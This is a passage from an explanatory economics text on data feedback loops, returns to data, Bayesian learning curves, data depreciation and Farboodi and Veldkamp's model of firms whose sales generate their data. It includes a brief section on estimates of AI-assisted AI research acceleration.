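Solow was just as interested in alternatives to the knife edge. *Learning from ‘Learning by Doing’*, a book that includes lectures he gave at Stanford in 1993, separates continuous improvement from innovation. Improvement comes with investment and reduces the labour per unit of output fairly smoothly, while innovations arrive at random and reduce it in jumps. Because progress has two sources, the theory depends less on the exact value of the learning exponent.

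The objection also applies to growth through research. In Romer's later model, the growth rate is proportional to the amount of research. Jones (1995) argued that the record of industrialised countries contradicts this prediction. The number of research scientists and engineers in the United States had risen more than fivefold since the early 1950s, but productivity growth had not risen with it. Jones modified the model to fit this record, which made long-run growth depend on parameters such as population growth, much as in Arrow's model. According to *Second-wave endogenous growth models and automation*, an essay on how growth theorists responded, models of this type assume that each advance makes the next one harder, which means that *p* is below 1 in the notation used here.

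Measurements of learning also suggest a low exponent. Wright's curve for aircraft has an exponent of about one third, and Groth uses an approximation to convert the wartime shipbuilding figures into exponents of 0.17 to 0.35 (the exact formula gives 0.18 to 0.40). An exponent for a whole economy should be higher, because firms also learn from one another. Groth's rough guess is that this at most doubles the effect, which makes anything above about two thirds implausible. Thompson's work on the Liberty ships suggests that the shipbuilding figures overstate learning, so the true value is probably even further from 1.

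Arrow's version also has a problem, because it implies that a growing population keeps technology advancing. Young noted that China's population grew enormously in the 600 years after the Song dynasty, which ended in the thirteenth century, while its technology stagnated. One country's history cannot refute a growth model, since wars and institutions also affect technology, but it suggests that a ceiling may describe learning better than a slowly flattening curve.

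Applied to data, the objection means that a linear model alone is not a good reason to expect endless exponential growth, but growth need not slow down soon. If the exponent in Solow's example were 0.95 instead of 1.05, growth would start at 10% a year and take 200 years to fall to 5%. Rounding 0.95 up to 1 would therefore have little effect on a five-year plan.

### Results that come from the assumed form

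Some models of the data economy seem to show that data creates increasing returns when they have in fact assumed it. Hu (2026), in *The Nexus between Dataization and Technological Progress in General Equilibrium of Macroeconomics*, provides a clear example. Hu starts from a standard production function,

$$y = (zk)^\alpha l^\beta$$

where *y* is output, *k* capital, *l* labour, and *z* is now the level of technology. Hu then assumes that technology is a power of data, $z = d^\eta$ with *η* between 0 and 1, and that data is a fixed share of output, $d = \theta y$. Substituting one equation into another gives

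$$y = \theta^{\frac{\alpha\eta}{1-\alpha\eta}}\, k^{\frac{\alpha}{1-\alpha\eta}}\, l^{\frac{\beta}{1-\alpha\eta}}$$

Without data, the exponents on capital and labour add up to *α* + *β*. With data, that sum is divided by 1 − *αη*, which always makes it larger. If *α* is 0.4, *β* is 0.6 and *η* is 0.5, doubling capital and labour multiplies output by 2.4 instead of 2.

Hu presents this as showing that returns to scale are always greater when data is used in production. The algebra is right, but any positive *η* would give the same answer, so the result is not evidence about real firms. The effect in real firms depends on how large *η* is and whether it stays constant as data grows.

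In Hu's equation, technology is a power function of data, $d^\eta$, although Hu describes the relation as exponential. With *η* below 1, the function has diminishing returns, so doubling the data less than doubles the technology. Hu's example fits this better than it fits exponential growth. A self-driving system is 80% accurate after a million kilometres of driving data, and ten times as much data might raise that to 95%. If technology is measured by accuracy, it has risen by 19%, and *η* is about 0.07. If it is measured by the number of decisions per error, it has risen from 5 to 20, and *η* is about 0.6. The same improvement therefore implies almost no increasing returns or quite a lot of them, depending on which measure the modeller uses.

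Hu builds on a model by Charles Jones and Christopher Tonetti in which data contributes directly to productivity. Farboodi and Veldkamp accept this simplification for Jones and Tonetti's question of how to weigh growth against privacy. But they argue that a model that doesn't treat data as a means of prediction leaves out the conflict between increasing and diminishing returns, and that this conflict is central to data's value.

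Where data enters the equation can matter as much as the shape of the curve. In Farboodi and Veldkamp's main model, data determines the level of a product's quality, so a limit on how well firms can forecast also limits output. In an extension, data instead determines how much the firm improves the product each period, and the improvements accumulate. Growth can then continue forever even if the size of each improvement is limited. They note that this makes sense only if transaction records can help firms discover technologies that sustain growth. A drug company's trial records might do that, but a log of delivery times seems unlikely to.

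### Adding up several loops

Each example so far has had one loop, but a firm may have several. The delivery company may plan better routes with its data and also spend its extra profit on sensors that collect more data. In *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) give a rule for combining loops, which they developed to study AI systems that help to build better AI systems. The rule is to multiply the elasticities along each loop, add the results, and compare the total with 1. If the total is below 1, the growth rate falls as the stock grows. If it is above 1, the growth rate rises without any increase in outside inputs, a case they call *self-sustaining acceleration*. If it is exactly 1, growth is exponential, and they too call this case a knife edge.

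The total plays the same role as the exponent *p*, but Cunningham and colleagues do not assume it stays constant. A loop's total can be above 1 for a while before the loop reaches a bottleneck, which produces what they call a growth spurt.

In their basic model, the stock is algorithmic efficiency, which rises when developers need less computing power to train a system to a given level of ability. Efficiency affects its own growth directly, because past discoveries make the next ones easier or harder to find, and through AI, because better algorithms produce more capable AI, which helps to find further improvements. Suppose 1% more efficiency directly speeds up discovery by 0.4%. It also raises AI capability by 0.5%, and each 1% of capability speeds up discovery by 0.6%. The total is 0.4 + (0.5 × 0.6), or 0.7, which is below 1, so growth slows down. These numbers are again invented, but Cunningham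 and colleagues report that the direct elasticity (0.4 in this example) is well below 1 in industries from agriculture to semiconductors. To keep growth from slowing, the loop through AI would have to raise the total to at least 1.

The rule also explains the S-shaped example, which has a single loop, so the total is the elasticity of output with respect to data. This elasticity is 1.28 at the threshold of 50 units, so any small gain or loss of data grows. It is 0.53 and 0.59 at the two stable levels, so small disturbances shrink.

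Data gets a term of its own when Cunningham and colleagues add the wider economy. More capable AI raises output, higher output generates more data, and more data makes AI more capable. Because several stocks now grow at once, they replace the simple total with a longer condition, in which data contributes

$$\varepsilon_{Y,C} \times \varepsilon_{C,D}$$

The first factor is the percentage rise in output from 1% more capability, and the second is the percentage rise in capability from 1% more data. The link from output to new data does not appear as a factor because it is assumed to be one for one, which amounts to a constant *z* in the loop equation. If the factors were 0.5 and 0.2, the data loop would contribute 0.1 to a sum that has to exceed 1. Output can mean a country's GDP or a single AI company's revenue.

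The condition has no counterpart to the loss rate *d*. This simplification is reasonable when the stock is growing fast, but poor when a firm is close to its steady state, where losses offset most of the new data.

Cunningham and colleagues' numerical estimate covers only AI research, leaving out the data loop and the other economic loops. They measure AI capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index, a score that combines many benchmarks. They estimate that acceleration would sustain itself if each extra point on the index raised research productivity by at least 15%, and they put the actual gain at about 9%. The 9% is based on a survey in which engineers at the AI company Anthropic reported that its models made them four times as productive. Cunningham and colleagues spread that gain over the 16 index points between the company's Claude 3.7 Sonnet, released in February 2025, and its Claude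 Opus 4.8. They think the fourfold figure is very likely too high, but they also think the gain per point has been rising, so they do not rule out self-sustaining acceleration in the near future.

Whether the 9% falls short of the 15% threshold depends on growth rates that are uncertain. The 15% assumes that algorithmic efficiency and research inputs have both tripled each year. Cunningham and colleagues also cite a 2026 estimate that efficiency improves tenfold a year, which would lower the threshold to about 7% and put the 9% above it. Faster growth in research inputs would raise the threshold again, and they cite signs of that too. OpenAI reported that the share of its research computing used to run AI for internal coding had grown 100-fold in six months. The calculation shows which quantities to measure, but it does not settle whether AI research is above or below the threshold. It also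 does not indicate how strong the data loop is in AI companies, let alone in a delivery company.

### When a straight line will do

Any smooth curve is nearly straight over a short enough stretch. A linear equation therefore works well for small changes around a firm's current position, provided that the analyst measures the slope there and not in the firm's early days. The firm on the saturating curve has settled at 178 units of data, where the slope is about 0.05, compared with 0.4 at the beginning. If better scanners let the firm collect 5% more data per unit of output, a line with that slope predicts that its stock will rise to 190.3, close to the true value of 190.1. But if the firm doubles the data it collects, the line predicts 547, well above the true value of 424.

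A linear model is fairly safe for a manager deciding whether to buy scanners, but not for an investor who wants to know whether the company will eventually dominate its industry, because the answer depends on a part of the curve that the company has not reached. A linear model also cannot represent a trap, because it has no second steady state.

Collecting the early observations more carefully does not solve the problem. The next table compares three equations for the same young firm, again with *z* at 1 and *d* at 0.2.

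| Link from data to output | Output at *D* = 0 | *D* = 10 | *D* = 20 | Long run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Straight line: 10 + 0.333*D* | 10 | 13.3 | 16.7 | grows for ever |
| Power function: 10 + 0.486*D*^0.874 | 10 | 13.6 | 16.7 | about 300 |
| Saturating: 10 + 40*D*/(*D* + 100) | 10 | 13.6 | 16.7 | about 36 |

The three equations differ by at most 3% up to 20 units of data. If the weather and holidays move the firm's output by 5% from month to month, the firm can't realistically tell which equation describes it. Yet one equation implies a firm more than eight times as large as another does, and the third implies a firm with no limit to its size. The growth regimes are similarly hard to tell apart. After two years, output is 1.21, 1.22 or 1.23, depending on the regime, and the path on which output goes to infinity looks much like the one on which growth is slowing.

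Researchers studying learning by doing faced this difficulty decades ago. Young lists several early studies that argued for a ceiling on learning without formally testing for one, while most later work used the log-linear form. In 1973, Levhari and Sheshinski tried an alternative in which the elasticity changes with experience. It fitted their data as well as the log-linear form did, so they could not tell which form was right. A much longer record provided clearer evidence. In a 1991 study of 50 years of British steel rail production, Head found no statistically significant effect of experience in the last 25 years. An analyst who had only the first 25 years of data would have had little reason to expect that result.

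## Why extra data adds less and old data loses value

If a firm's early records cannot show whether its returns to data will level off, a modeller needs another reason to choose one curve over another. *The Bayesian Foundations of Learning by Doing* (Jovanovic and Nyarko, 1994) provides one. It treats experience as information about the best way to do a job, so its model applies equally well to data.

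### Learning where the target is

Suppose the delivery company decides each morning how many driver-hours to give a district. Some number will turn out to be exactly right that day, but the company has to choose before it finds out. If *y* is the right number and *z* is the company's choice, output is

$$q = 1 - (y - z)^2$$

in units that make the output of a perfect choice equal to 1. Because the formula squares the miss, a miss twice as large costs four times as much.

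The right number fluctuates from day to day around an average that the company doesn't know. Its best choice is its current estimate of that average. The expected squared miss then has two parts: *V*, the variance of the estimate, which measures how unsure the company is about the average, and *s*, the variance of the daily fluctuations. Expected output is therefore

$$1 - V - s$$

At the end of the day the company sees what the right number was. This tells it something about the average, but not everything, since the day may have been unusual. The company combines the observation with its earlier estimate using Bayes' rule, which gives each a weight in proportion to its *precision*, or one divided by its variance. The precisions simply add up. If *x* is the variance of the company's first guess, its precision after *n* uses of the method is $1/x + n/s$, and its variance is

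$$V = \frac{sx}{s + nx}$$

The table uses an *x* of 0.6 and an *s* of 0.2.

| Uses (*n*) | Precision | Variance (*V*) | Expected output |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.7 | 0.60 | 0.20 |
| 1 | 6.7 | 0.15 | 0.65 |
| 2 | 11.7 | 0.09 | 0.71 |
| 10 | 51.7 | 0.02 | 0.78 |
| 100 | 501.7 | 0.002 | 0.798 |

Every day adds 5 units of precision, but the first day provides three-quarters of everything the company can ever gain from learning. Returns diminish because output depends on the variance, which is the inverse of precision. Adding 5 to a precision of 1.7 cuts the variance by 75%, but adding 5 to 51.7 cuts it by only 9%.

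With these numbers, expected output can also be written as

$$0.2 + \frac{0.6\,n}{n + 1/3}$$

which has the same form as the saturating function in the earlier example of a curve that flattens. There the ceiling was an assumption. Here it follows from what the company is trying to do. Output can't exceed 0.80, because the daily fluctuations remain even when the company knows the average perfectly.

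The company learns as much from a bad choice as from a good one, because it sees the right number either way. It also gets one observation per use no matter how much it produces, so the model has no data feedback loop.

### How well the model fits real learning

In this simple form, people learn too fast. Once *n* is large, doubling it halves *V*, whereas the defects in the car plant that Levitt and colleagues studied fell by less than a fifth with each doubling of output. Jovanovic and Nyarko (1995), in *A Bayesian Learning Model Fitted to a Variety of Empirical Learning Curves*, slowed the learning down by splitting a job into *N* tasks and multiplying the results:

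$$(1 - V - s)^N$$

If a job has ten tasks, with the same *x* and *s* as before, and a mistake in one task spoils the work done on the others, output is almost zero at first. It reaches 13% of its ceiling after one use, 32% after two and 46% after three. The second use adds more than the first, and the third adds less than the second, so the curve is S-shaped. A complex job can therefore produce the range of increasing returns that a data trap requires, even if data has no effect on sales.

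They fitted the model to twelve sets of records. One covered about 3,100 operations to widen narrowed heart arteries, performed at 105 clinical centres between 1977 and 1981. Doctors succeeded in 56% of their first two operations and in 72–78% after about 110. The one-task model explained only 31% of the variation in success rates, because it predicted that doctors would learn nearly everything in their first few operations. A version that added an easy task to a complicated one with 50 parts explained 96%. That version has five adjustable numbers and was fitted to only 15 data points, so some of the improvement is bound to come from its flexibility. Equipment also improved in those years, with smaller catheters and sharper screens.

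In a flight-control experiment, 115 students practised landing simulated planes in 18 five-minute trials, and their average result rose almost fivefold. The model explained 93% of the variation between the trial averages. For the other ten curves, it explained between 56% (insurance sales) and 99% (new workers at a Western Electric factory) of the variation.

A good fit is only weak evidence that the mechanism is right, however. The best-fitting number of tasks in the flight experiment was 6, close to the seven or more decisions that the job required. But when Jovanovic and Nyarko also made the model match the spread of the students' results, the number rose to 77, while the variation explained fell only from 93.1% to 92.6%. At Western Electric, engineers thought the jobs in one plant were the most complex, but the model's estimates were highest for another. The records support the general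 shape of the curve, with its early gains and later plateau, much better than they support the explanation based on targets.

Zvi Griliches, an economist who commented on the paper when it appeared, doubted that most learning is of this kind. He argued that a trainee often knows exactly what the result should be and just needs practice and talent to achieve it. This objection is stronger for experience than for data, because practice improves a surgeon's hands, while trip records can help a company only through the information they contain.

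### Why an expert may keep an old method

A firm can learn only so much about one method, so long-run growth in this model requires it to keep switching to better ones. Switching has no direct cost, but the firm understands a new method less well than its old one. Jovanovic and Nyarko's 1994 paper showed that this can make the most skilled firm the least willing to switch.

Suppose a new method appears that would produce 30% more than the old one if the firm knew both equally well. If the firm's variance on the old method is *V*, its variance on the new one is 0.5*V* + 0.2, because half the old uncertainty carries over and switching methods adds new uncertainty. Daily fluctuations still have a variance of 0.2.

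An expert that has used the old method ten times can expect to produce 0.78 with it and 0.77 with the new one, so it keeps the old one. A rival that has used the old method once can expect 0.65 from it and 0.68 from the new one, so it switches. If another method, again 30% better, appears in the next period, the rival switches again and produces 0.92. The expert still gains nothing by switching, and its output rises slowly towards 0.80. Jovanovic and Nyarko call this overtaking in *Learning by Doing and the Choice of Technology* (1996), the published version of the argument.

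The result depends on how much knowledge carries over to the new method. If most of it does, the skilled firm may upgrade, while the less skilled firm first needs more practice with the old method.

Overtaking of this kind also depends on the firms being short-sighted. The expert in the example compares only this period's output. Switching would reduce its output by about 0.01 now, but in the next period it could produce 0.91 instead of 0.78, even without switching again. Karp and Lee (2000), in *Learning-by-Doing and the Choice of Technology*, proved that overtaking never happens if firms are patient enough, a result also in the 1994 working paper. It remains possible if firms care only a little about the future. Overtaking therefore seems a better explanation for a company whose managers need results this quarter, or that can't borrow cheaply, than for a rich company with a long horizon.

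### When the target moves

So far the average has not changed, and the company has kept everything it has learned about that average. The economist Henry Farber said in the discussion of the 1995 paper that a learning model with a fixed target had not fitted wage data well, because the real targets move over time. The best number of driver-hours for a district also changes as offices close and people move into new flats.

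In Farboodi and Veldkamp's model, the target keeps a fraction *r* of its distance from its long-run level each period, and a random shock with variance *v* also moves it. When *r* is close to 1, conditions persist. They call the precision of the firm's forecast its *stock of knowledge*, written here as *W*, so the forecast's variance today is 1/*W*.

Suppose the firm learns nothing new for one period. Its uncertainty about today's target carries over, multiplied by *r*², and the shock adds *v*. The variance of its forecast for the next period is therefore

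$$\frac{r^2}{W} + v$$

Turning this back into a precision gives the knowledge that the firm still has:

$$\frac{W}{r^2 + vW}$$

The share lost, which is the rate of data depreciation, is

$$1 - \frac{1}{r^2 + vW}$$

In this model, the share lost each year rises with *W*, whereas in an ordinary model of machinery it is constant. The next table uses Farboodi and Veldkamp's values of 0.98 for *r* and 0.0026 for *v*. The levels of *W* are illustrative.

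| Knowledge now (*W*) | Typical forecast error | Knowledge left after one period | Share lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 0.14 | 46 | 8% |
| 100 | 0.10 | 82 | 18% |
| 400 | 0.05 | 200 | 50% |
| Unlimited | 0 | 385 | all but a finite amount |

If a boat drifts about a hundred metres an hour in an unknown direction, a sailor who knew its position to within a metre will know it only to within about a hundred metres after an hour without a new reading. A sailor who knew it to within a kilometre will be hardly worse off. The shock affects firms in the same way. It adds 0.0026 to every firm's variance, which is small beside the 0.02 of a firm with a *W* of 50 but more than doubles the 0.0025 of a firm with a *W* of 400.

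A firm can carry at most 1/*v* units of knowledge into the next period, or about 385 with these values, because even a firm that knew today's target exactly would not know the next shock. After another period without new data, that firm would have 196 units left. If a firm stops collecting data altogether, its knowledge falls towards about 15 units, which is what it would know from the target's long-run behaviour alone.

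A lead in data therefore shrinks quickly unless the leader keeps collecting. If one firm has 400 units of knowledge, another has 100, and both stop collecting data, they have 71 and 50 units after five periods. The leader then has about 1.4 times as much knowledge as the other firm, down from four times as much.

Farboodi and Veldkamp's rule also makes endless growth harder than in the linear loop, where each unit of data only had to bring in more than 0.2 new units. Under their rule, the share lost approaches 100% as knowledge grows, so each unit of knowledge would have to bring in at least one new unit every period. A constant rate of loss is still a good approximation for a firm whose stock hardly changes, but it can mislead for a growing firm. In Farboodi and Veldkamp's calibration, a fixed rate taken from accounting rules undervalued data by about 50%.

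The percentages in the table are only as accurate as the values of *r* and *v* used to calculate them. Farboodi and Veldkamp had no direct measure of how the best way to produce changes, so they estimated both values from American productivity figures, arguing that technology drives both productivity and the best way to produce. A single pair of values can't fit every kind of data. Farboodi and Veldkamp expect records of where customers live to stay useful much longer than records of stock exchange orders.

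### Old text as a test

Evidence from a different setting supports the idea that large stocks of data lose proportionally more value. In *Time and the Value of Data*, Valavi, Hestness and colleagues (2022) studied programs that predict the next word in a text. They trained a small version of OpenAI's language model GPT-2 separately on Reddit posts and comments from different periods between 2006 and 2018. They then tested each model on text from other periods and estimated how much text from the test period would have given the same accuracy. After about seven years, 100 megabytes of text was worth as much as 50 megabytes of current text.

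They also proved that an unlimited amount of old data is worth only a limited amount of fresh data. A program trained on endless text from 1900 would learn the language of 1900 perfectly, but not the word "iPhone". Its remaining errors would come from changes in the language, and more text from 1900 couldn't remove them. The proof does not assume a target that drifts with normally distributed shocks, so the limit on old data's value does not depend on Farboodi and Veldkamp's equation. In the Reddit experiment, too, the loss from using old text was larger for larger datasets. That experiment covered one task on one website, so the seven-year figure may not apply to parcels or prices.

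Valavi and colleagues argue that adding old data can make a program's predictions worse, so a firm may gain by deleting it. This can't happen in Farboodi and Veldkamp's model, because the firm knows how fast conditions change and gives old data the right weight. Valavi and colleagues agree that reweighting old data would be better than deleting it. But the right weights change as the dataset grows, and a firm would have to keep re-estimating them on all its data, so real firms probably lose somewhat more than the formula implies.

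In Farboodi and Veldkamp's model, old data keeps its value only because unpredictable disturbances prevent the firm from working out exactly where the target was. After each period the firm sees how good its product was. Without the disturbances, it could locate the target exactly from that result, and all its earlier records would become worthless.

### Two limits on output

The limit of 1/*v* applies to the knowledge a firm retains. Output is bounded for two further reasons, each sufficient on its own.

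First, a forecast error can't be smaller than zero. In the driver-hours example, a company that knew the right number for every day in advance would produce 1, and more data couldn't raise its output. Second, data can't remove all of the error. The unpredictable daily fluctuations in the example had a variance of 0.2, which lowered the maximum output from 1 to 0.80.

Farboodi and Veldkamp prove that, in their main model, data can sustain growth only if perfect foresight would make output infinite and today's data could reveal everything that matters for production tomorrow. Suppose output were one divided by the expected squared forecast error, so that it rose without limit as the error approached zero. If unlearnable fluctuations kept the expected squared error from falling below 0.2, output could not exceed 5. If the company could predict those fluctuations too, output would equal the precision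 of its forecast, and each observation would add as much as the last.

The second condition is unrealistic, since no delivery company can foresee every burst tyre. Farboodi and Veldkamp also argue against the first condition. If a society knew tomorrow's conditions today, it could produce today what it would otherwise have produced tomorrow, which is a finite amount. This argument is convincing as long as better forecasts don't change what people know how to make.

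Their calibrated model suggests how far away the ceiling might be. With unlimited data, American GDP would have been almost 30% higher in 2003 but only 12% higher in 2018, because firms had already made many of the available gains by then. These figures depend on the assumed link between forecast errors and quality, so they illustrate the ceiling but do not show that one exists.

### Which assumptions the ceiling needs

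The shape of the learning curve depends little on the exact penalty for a miss. It stayed much the same when Jovanovic and Nyarko made output fall in proportion to the miss instead of its square, and let overshooting reduce output more than undershooting.

They also let the fluctuations persist, so that a busy Monday makes a busy Tuesday more likely. This has two effects on the gains, which roughly cancel. The company learns the long-run average more slowly, which they had expected to slow the gains, but it can also use Monday's fluctuation to predict Tuesday's. The part of the fluctuation that nobody can predict limits output.

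Assuming that shocks are normally distributed is a more serious simplification. It makes knowledge decay smoothly and predictably, by 18% in one period and a little less in the next, but a pandemic that empties a district's offices can make years of delivery records useless within a week. Rare events also weaken the claim that the first few observations contain most of the value. A company learns about ordinary traffic in a month, but it may need decades of records to learn how floods affect its routes. More realistic shocks would change how quickly returns diminish and how suddenly old data loses its value. The ceiling would remain, because forecast errors cannot fall below zero.

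Extra data can add more when a firm is not limited to one fixed task. Farboodi and Veldkamp extend their model to a product with many attributes, such as its colour or the supplier of its materials. The firm has a separate stock of knowledge about each attribute, and learns most about those that matter most in the product it chooses to make. If the list of attributes is fixed, each attribute has a ceiling and so does the firm. But learning need not slow down overall, as in Young's model of successive technologies. Griliches pointed out that people who have mastered one topic move on to another. In the example with an *x* of 0.6, ten observations of one task raise output by 0.58, while one observation of each of ten separate tasks raises their combined output by 4.5.

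The most important assumption is that data only improves forecasts and never adds to what the firm can do. Farboodi and Veldkamp drop this assumption in an extension, intended for data used in research, where improvements in quality accumulate. Suppose the target is fixed and each period's improvement is 0.3 minus the expected squared miss, or zero if that is negative. With the same *x* and *s* as before, the first observation brings no improvement because the expected squared miss is still 0.35. After the second, quality rises by 0.014 per period, and the improvements approach 0.1 as the firm learns more. Quality can now rise without limit, but its percentage growth rate still falls because the improvements level off. For that rate to stay constant, each improvement would have to multiply quality instead of adding to it.

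If research uses data in this way, growth can continue even when data loses value quickly. In *Knowledge Accumulation, Privacy, and Growth in a Data Economy*, Cong, Xie and Zhang (2021) made data an input to research and let a constant share of it go out of date each period. Steady growth was similar to that in their main model, in which all data becomes useless after one period. On a steady path, the stock of data grows as fast as the flow of new data, so depreciation affects only the ratio between them. If the flow grows by 3% a year, so does the stock, which equals about eight years of new data if 10% of it goes out of date each year and about three years if 30% does.

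Farboodi and Veldkamp's faster depreciation would probably not change this. The firm would carry over at most a fixed amount of knowledge while its fresh data kept growing, so fresh data would come to make up almost all of its stock. The growth comes from an equation in which research keeps turning data into new knowledge. Like the increasing returns in Hu's model, this is an assumption until someone measures it.

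## A firm whose sales produce its data

The firm described so far makes no choices about its data. A real delivery company decides how many vans to rent, and if it knows that trips produce useful records, it may rent more than today's parcels justify. The June 2026 version of Farboodi and Veldkamp's model adds this decision and a market in which firms buy and sell data.

### What the firm decides

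A firm that rents *k* units of capital, such as vans, makes $k^a$ units of a good. The exponent *a* is between 0 and 1, so each extra van adds less than the one before. (In the earlier growth equations, *a* stood for the elasticity with respect to data. Here it belongs to capital.) Each unit has quality *A*, so quality-adjusted output is

$$Ak^a$$

As in the example of driver-hours, quality depends on how closely the firm's choice matches a moving target. In the simplest version,

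$$A = M - \frac{1}{W} - s$$

where *M* is the quality of a perfect choice, *W* is the firm's stock of knowledge, and *s* is the variance of the fluctuations that nobody can predict.

The firm collects *z* data points per unit it makes, or $zk^a$ in total. A bad delivery therefore produces as much data as a good one. If each data point adds one unit of precision, the firm's knowledge in the next period is

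$$W' = \frac{W}{r^2 + vW} + zk^a + \delta$$

The fraction is the knowledge that survives depreciation, and *δ* is the data the firm buys.

Firms can trade data because they all aim at the same target, which makes one firm's records useful to another. A firm can still use data it has sold, since data is non-rival, but it loses a share *ι* of that data with each sale. With *ι* at 0.1, a firm that sells 100 data points loses 10 if it sells them to one buyer and 100 if it sells them to ten. Without this loss, every firm would sell all its data to every other firm. Farboodi and Veldkamp suggest that the loss could represent a weaker lead over rivals, privacy rules or a transaction cost.

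The firm also pays an adjustment cost, *Ψ*, when its stock of knowledge changes. A company that has never analysed data needs new computers, workers with different skills, and managers who know how to use the results. Without this cost, a firm would buy the ideal amount of data on its first day, and there would be no gradual growth in the model.

These pieces come together in the value function, which gives the value of a firm with knowledge *W*:

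$$V(W) = \max_{k,\,\delta}\left\{PAk^a - \Psi - \pi\delta - Rk + \frac{V(W')}{1+R}\right\}$$

*P* is the price per unit of quality, *π* is the price of a data point, and *R* is both the rent on capital and the interest rate. The firm chooses *k* and *δ* to maximize the sum of this period's profit and the firm's discounted value next period. The slope of *V* is the value to the firm of one more unit of knowledge, so economists can use the model to value data that has never been sold.

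### How better goods lead to more data

Suppose first that the firm ignores the future value of its data, and neither trades data nor pays adjustment costs. It then chooses *k* to maximise $PAk^a - Rk$. It stops renting capital when the last unit earns just enough to cover its rent:

$$aPAk^{a-1} = R$$

Solving for *k* and substituting it into $zk^a$ gives the data generated:

$$z\left(\frac{aPA}{R}\right)^{\frac{a}{1-a}}$$

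So data is proportional to $A^{a/(1-a)}$. If *a* is 0.4, the exponent is two thirds, and doubling quality raises the data generated by about 59%. If *a* is 0.3, the rise is only 35%, because returns diminish faster as the firm expands.

A firm that looks ahead also counts the data as income. Let *B* be the value today of the data that comes with one unit of output:

$$B = \frac{zV'(W')}{1+R}$$

The firm then behaves as if each unit sold for *PA* + *B*. If a delivery sells for £4 and its data is worth £1, the firm makes as many deliveries as a short-sighted rival would at £5, which is 16% more than the rival would make at £4.

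This motive increases the amount of data but can weaken the loop. Suppose the company's quality doubles, so that a delivery sells for £8. The company now knows more, so another record may be worth only 40p. Its effective price has then risen from £5 to £8.40, and it generates 41% more data, while the short-sighted firm generates 59% more. Data-poor firms have the strongest reason to produce more to get data, so some of them partly catch up with data-rich firms.

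### Inflow and outflow

A firm's knowledge grows if the data it takes in (the *inflow*) exceeds the knowledge it loses as conditions change (the *outflow*). For example, with the depreciation values from the previous section, a small firm with 50 units of knowledge loses 4 units a period, and a large firm with 100 units loses 18. If the small firm generates 2 units, its stock falls to 48. If the large firm generates 25, its stock rises to 107, even though it loses more than the small firm.

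This can happen only if the firms' goods differ enormously in quality. With *a* at 0.4, a short-sighted firm generates 12.5 times as much data as another only if its quality is 44 times as high, so the small firm's goods must be almost worthless. Quality proportional to $1 - 49.4/W$ would produce both firms' figures. A firm on that curve shrinks if it has less than about 51 units of knowledge, and otherwise grows until it reaches about 126.

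Farboodi and Veldkamp's Proposition 1 gives conditions under which a single newcomer's growth first speeds up and then slows down. All the other firms have reached their steady states, and quality follows the simple formula above. The newcomer's net flow (inflow minus outflow) then rises with its knowledge, up to some level of *W*, if:

- *a* is below one half;
- adjustment costs are low enough;
- the general price level of goods is high enough;
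- the second derivative of the value function lies between some negative number and zero, so that extra knowledge loses value as the firm learns, but not too abruptly.

At high levels of *W*, the net flow falls as knowledge increases. Plotted against time, the firm's stock of knowledge traces an S.

The price condition is intuitive, since better quality makes a firm expand more when goods sell for more, so a high price strengthens the loop. The condition on the second derivative limits how quickly the motive to produce for data fades. The limit on *a* is more surprising, because a higher *a* makes output respond more strongly to quality. The proof uses this limit to ensure that the feedback is strongest where knowledge is lowest, so it is sufficient but probably not necessary.

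The proof also covers only small purchases of data. A newcomer with low adjustment costs would want to buy enough data to get past the slow start. The S-shape therefore describes a market where data is expensive or where the useful data is not for sale.

Farboodi and Veldkamp show that a newcomer's growth can slow from the start instead of first accelerating when *learnable risk*, the uncertainty that data can reduce, is abundant. In a version of the model where the firm gets a separate signal from its own results, this happens if the shocks to the target have a larger variance than the noise in that signal. The target then moves so much that diminishing returns outweigh the feedback at every level of knowledge.

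### When a slow start becomes a trap

A firm's data stock can follow an S-shaped path without a data trap. With the saturating curve in the section on linear and non-linear equations, the stock grows by 10 units a period at first, by 13.4 when it reaches about 41 units, and then ever more slowly until it stops at 178. A trap requires the net flow to be negative at some level below the steady state, as it is for the small firm with 50 units.

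Farboodi and Veldkamp describe such a trap, but it requires stricter conditions than an S-shape does. When quality follows their simple formula, the firm is short-sighted, and *a* is below one half, a trap exists only if a firm with no data would make goods of zero or negative quality. If its goods have any value, it sells a few, and the first records improve quality so much that data inflow exceeds outflow until the firm reaches the steady state. A fixed cost, which the model leaves out, could also create a trap.

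Patient firms are also less likely to be trapped. The small firm with 50 units needs only about two more to start growing. If it can see that it would then reach 126, it has good reason to buy them or to run extra trips at a loss. Firms that are far below the threshold or cannot borrow are most at risk. Farboodi and Veldkamp suggest that a government could collect data and share it with them, as China does with some companies.

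If the loop makes small firms grow slowly and mid-sized firms grow fast, an economy should have many small firms, some large ones and few in between. Veldkamp, Farboodi and colleagues argue in *Big Data and Firm Dynamics* that accumulating data makes the distribution of firm sizes more skewed. But a small firm that records much more data per sale has a higher *z*, and can overtake a larger one if it survives its early losses.

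Diminishing returns to data should eventually let small firms catch up. In their review *Data and Markets*, Farboodi and Veldkamp compare this with growth theory, which predicts that poor countries will catch up with rich ones for the same reason, although many have not. If small firms stay small for decades, they argue, the cause is probably something other than data, such as market power. Another possible cause is a second feedback loop, through financial markets. A large firm generates more data for investors, who can then forecast its earnings better and see less risk in lending to it. The firm can therefore raise money more cheaply and grow further, even if it never analyses its own records.

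### Early losses and free goods

A new firm may knowingly lose money. Proposition 2 covers the extreme case, in which a firm without data would make goods of negative expected quality. Such a firm can't earn a profit in any period unless it has made a loss in an earlier one, because it has to start by either producing bad goods or paying for data before it has anything to sell. If it does neither, it earns nothing.

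A firm with better goods can also choose to make a loss. Leaving out adjustment costs and data trade, this period's profit is

$$k^a\left[(1-a)PA - aB\right]$$

With *a* at 0.4, this is negative if the data from a sale is worth more than 1.5 times the price. A company that charges £4 per delivery would run at a loss only if the records of each delivery were worth more than £6. That seems plausible for a firm testing a new service, but not for an established parcel carrier.

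Farboodi and Veldkamp give the example of Amazon, which lost $2.8 billion in its early days before becoming very profitable. Its history fits their model but does not confirm that data explains the losses, because a company that was building warehouses and cutting prices to win customers would also have lost money at first, whatever its data was worth.

A firm's books include data it has bought but not data it has generated, so they understate the assets of a firm whose sales produce its data. In Farboodi and Veldkamp's simulation of a newcomer, the share of market value missing from the books rises from 15% to 30%. They see support for this in another study's estimate that intangible assets made up 17% of American firms' value in the late 1980s and 29% in 2015. That support is weak, since those figures cover all intangible assets, including brands and patents, and describe established firms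 over three decades.

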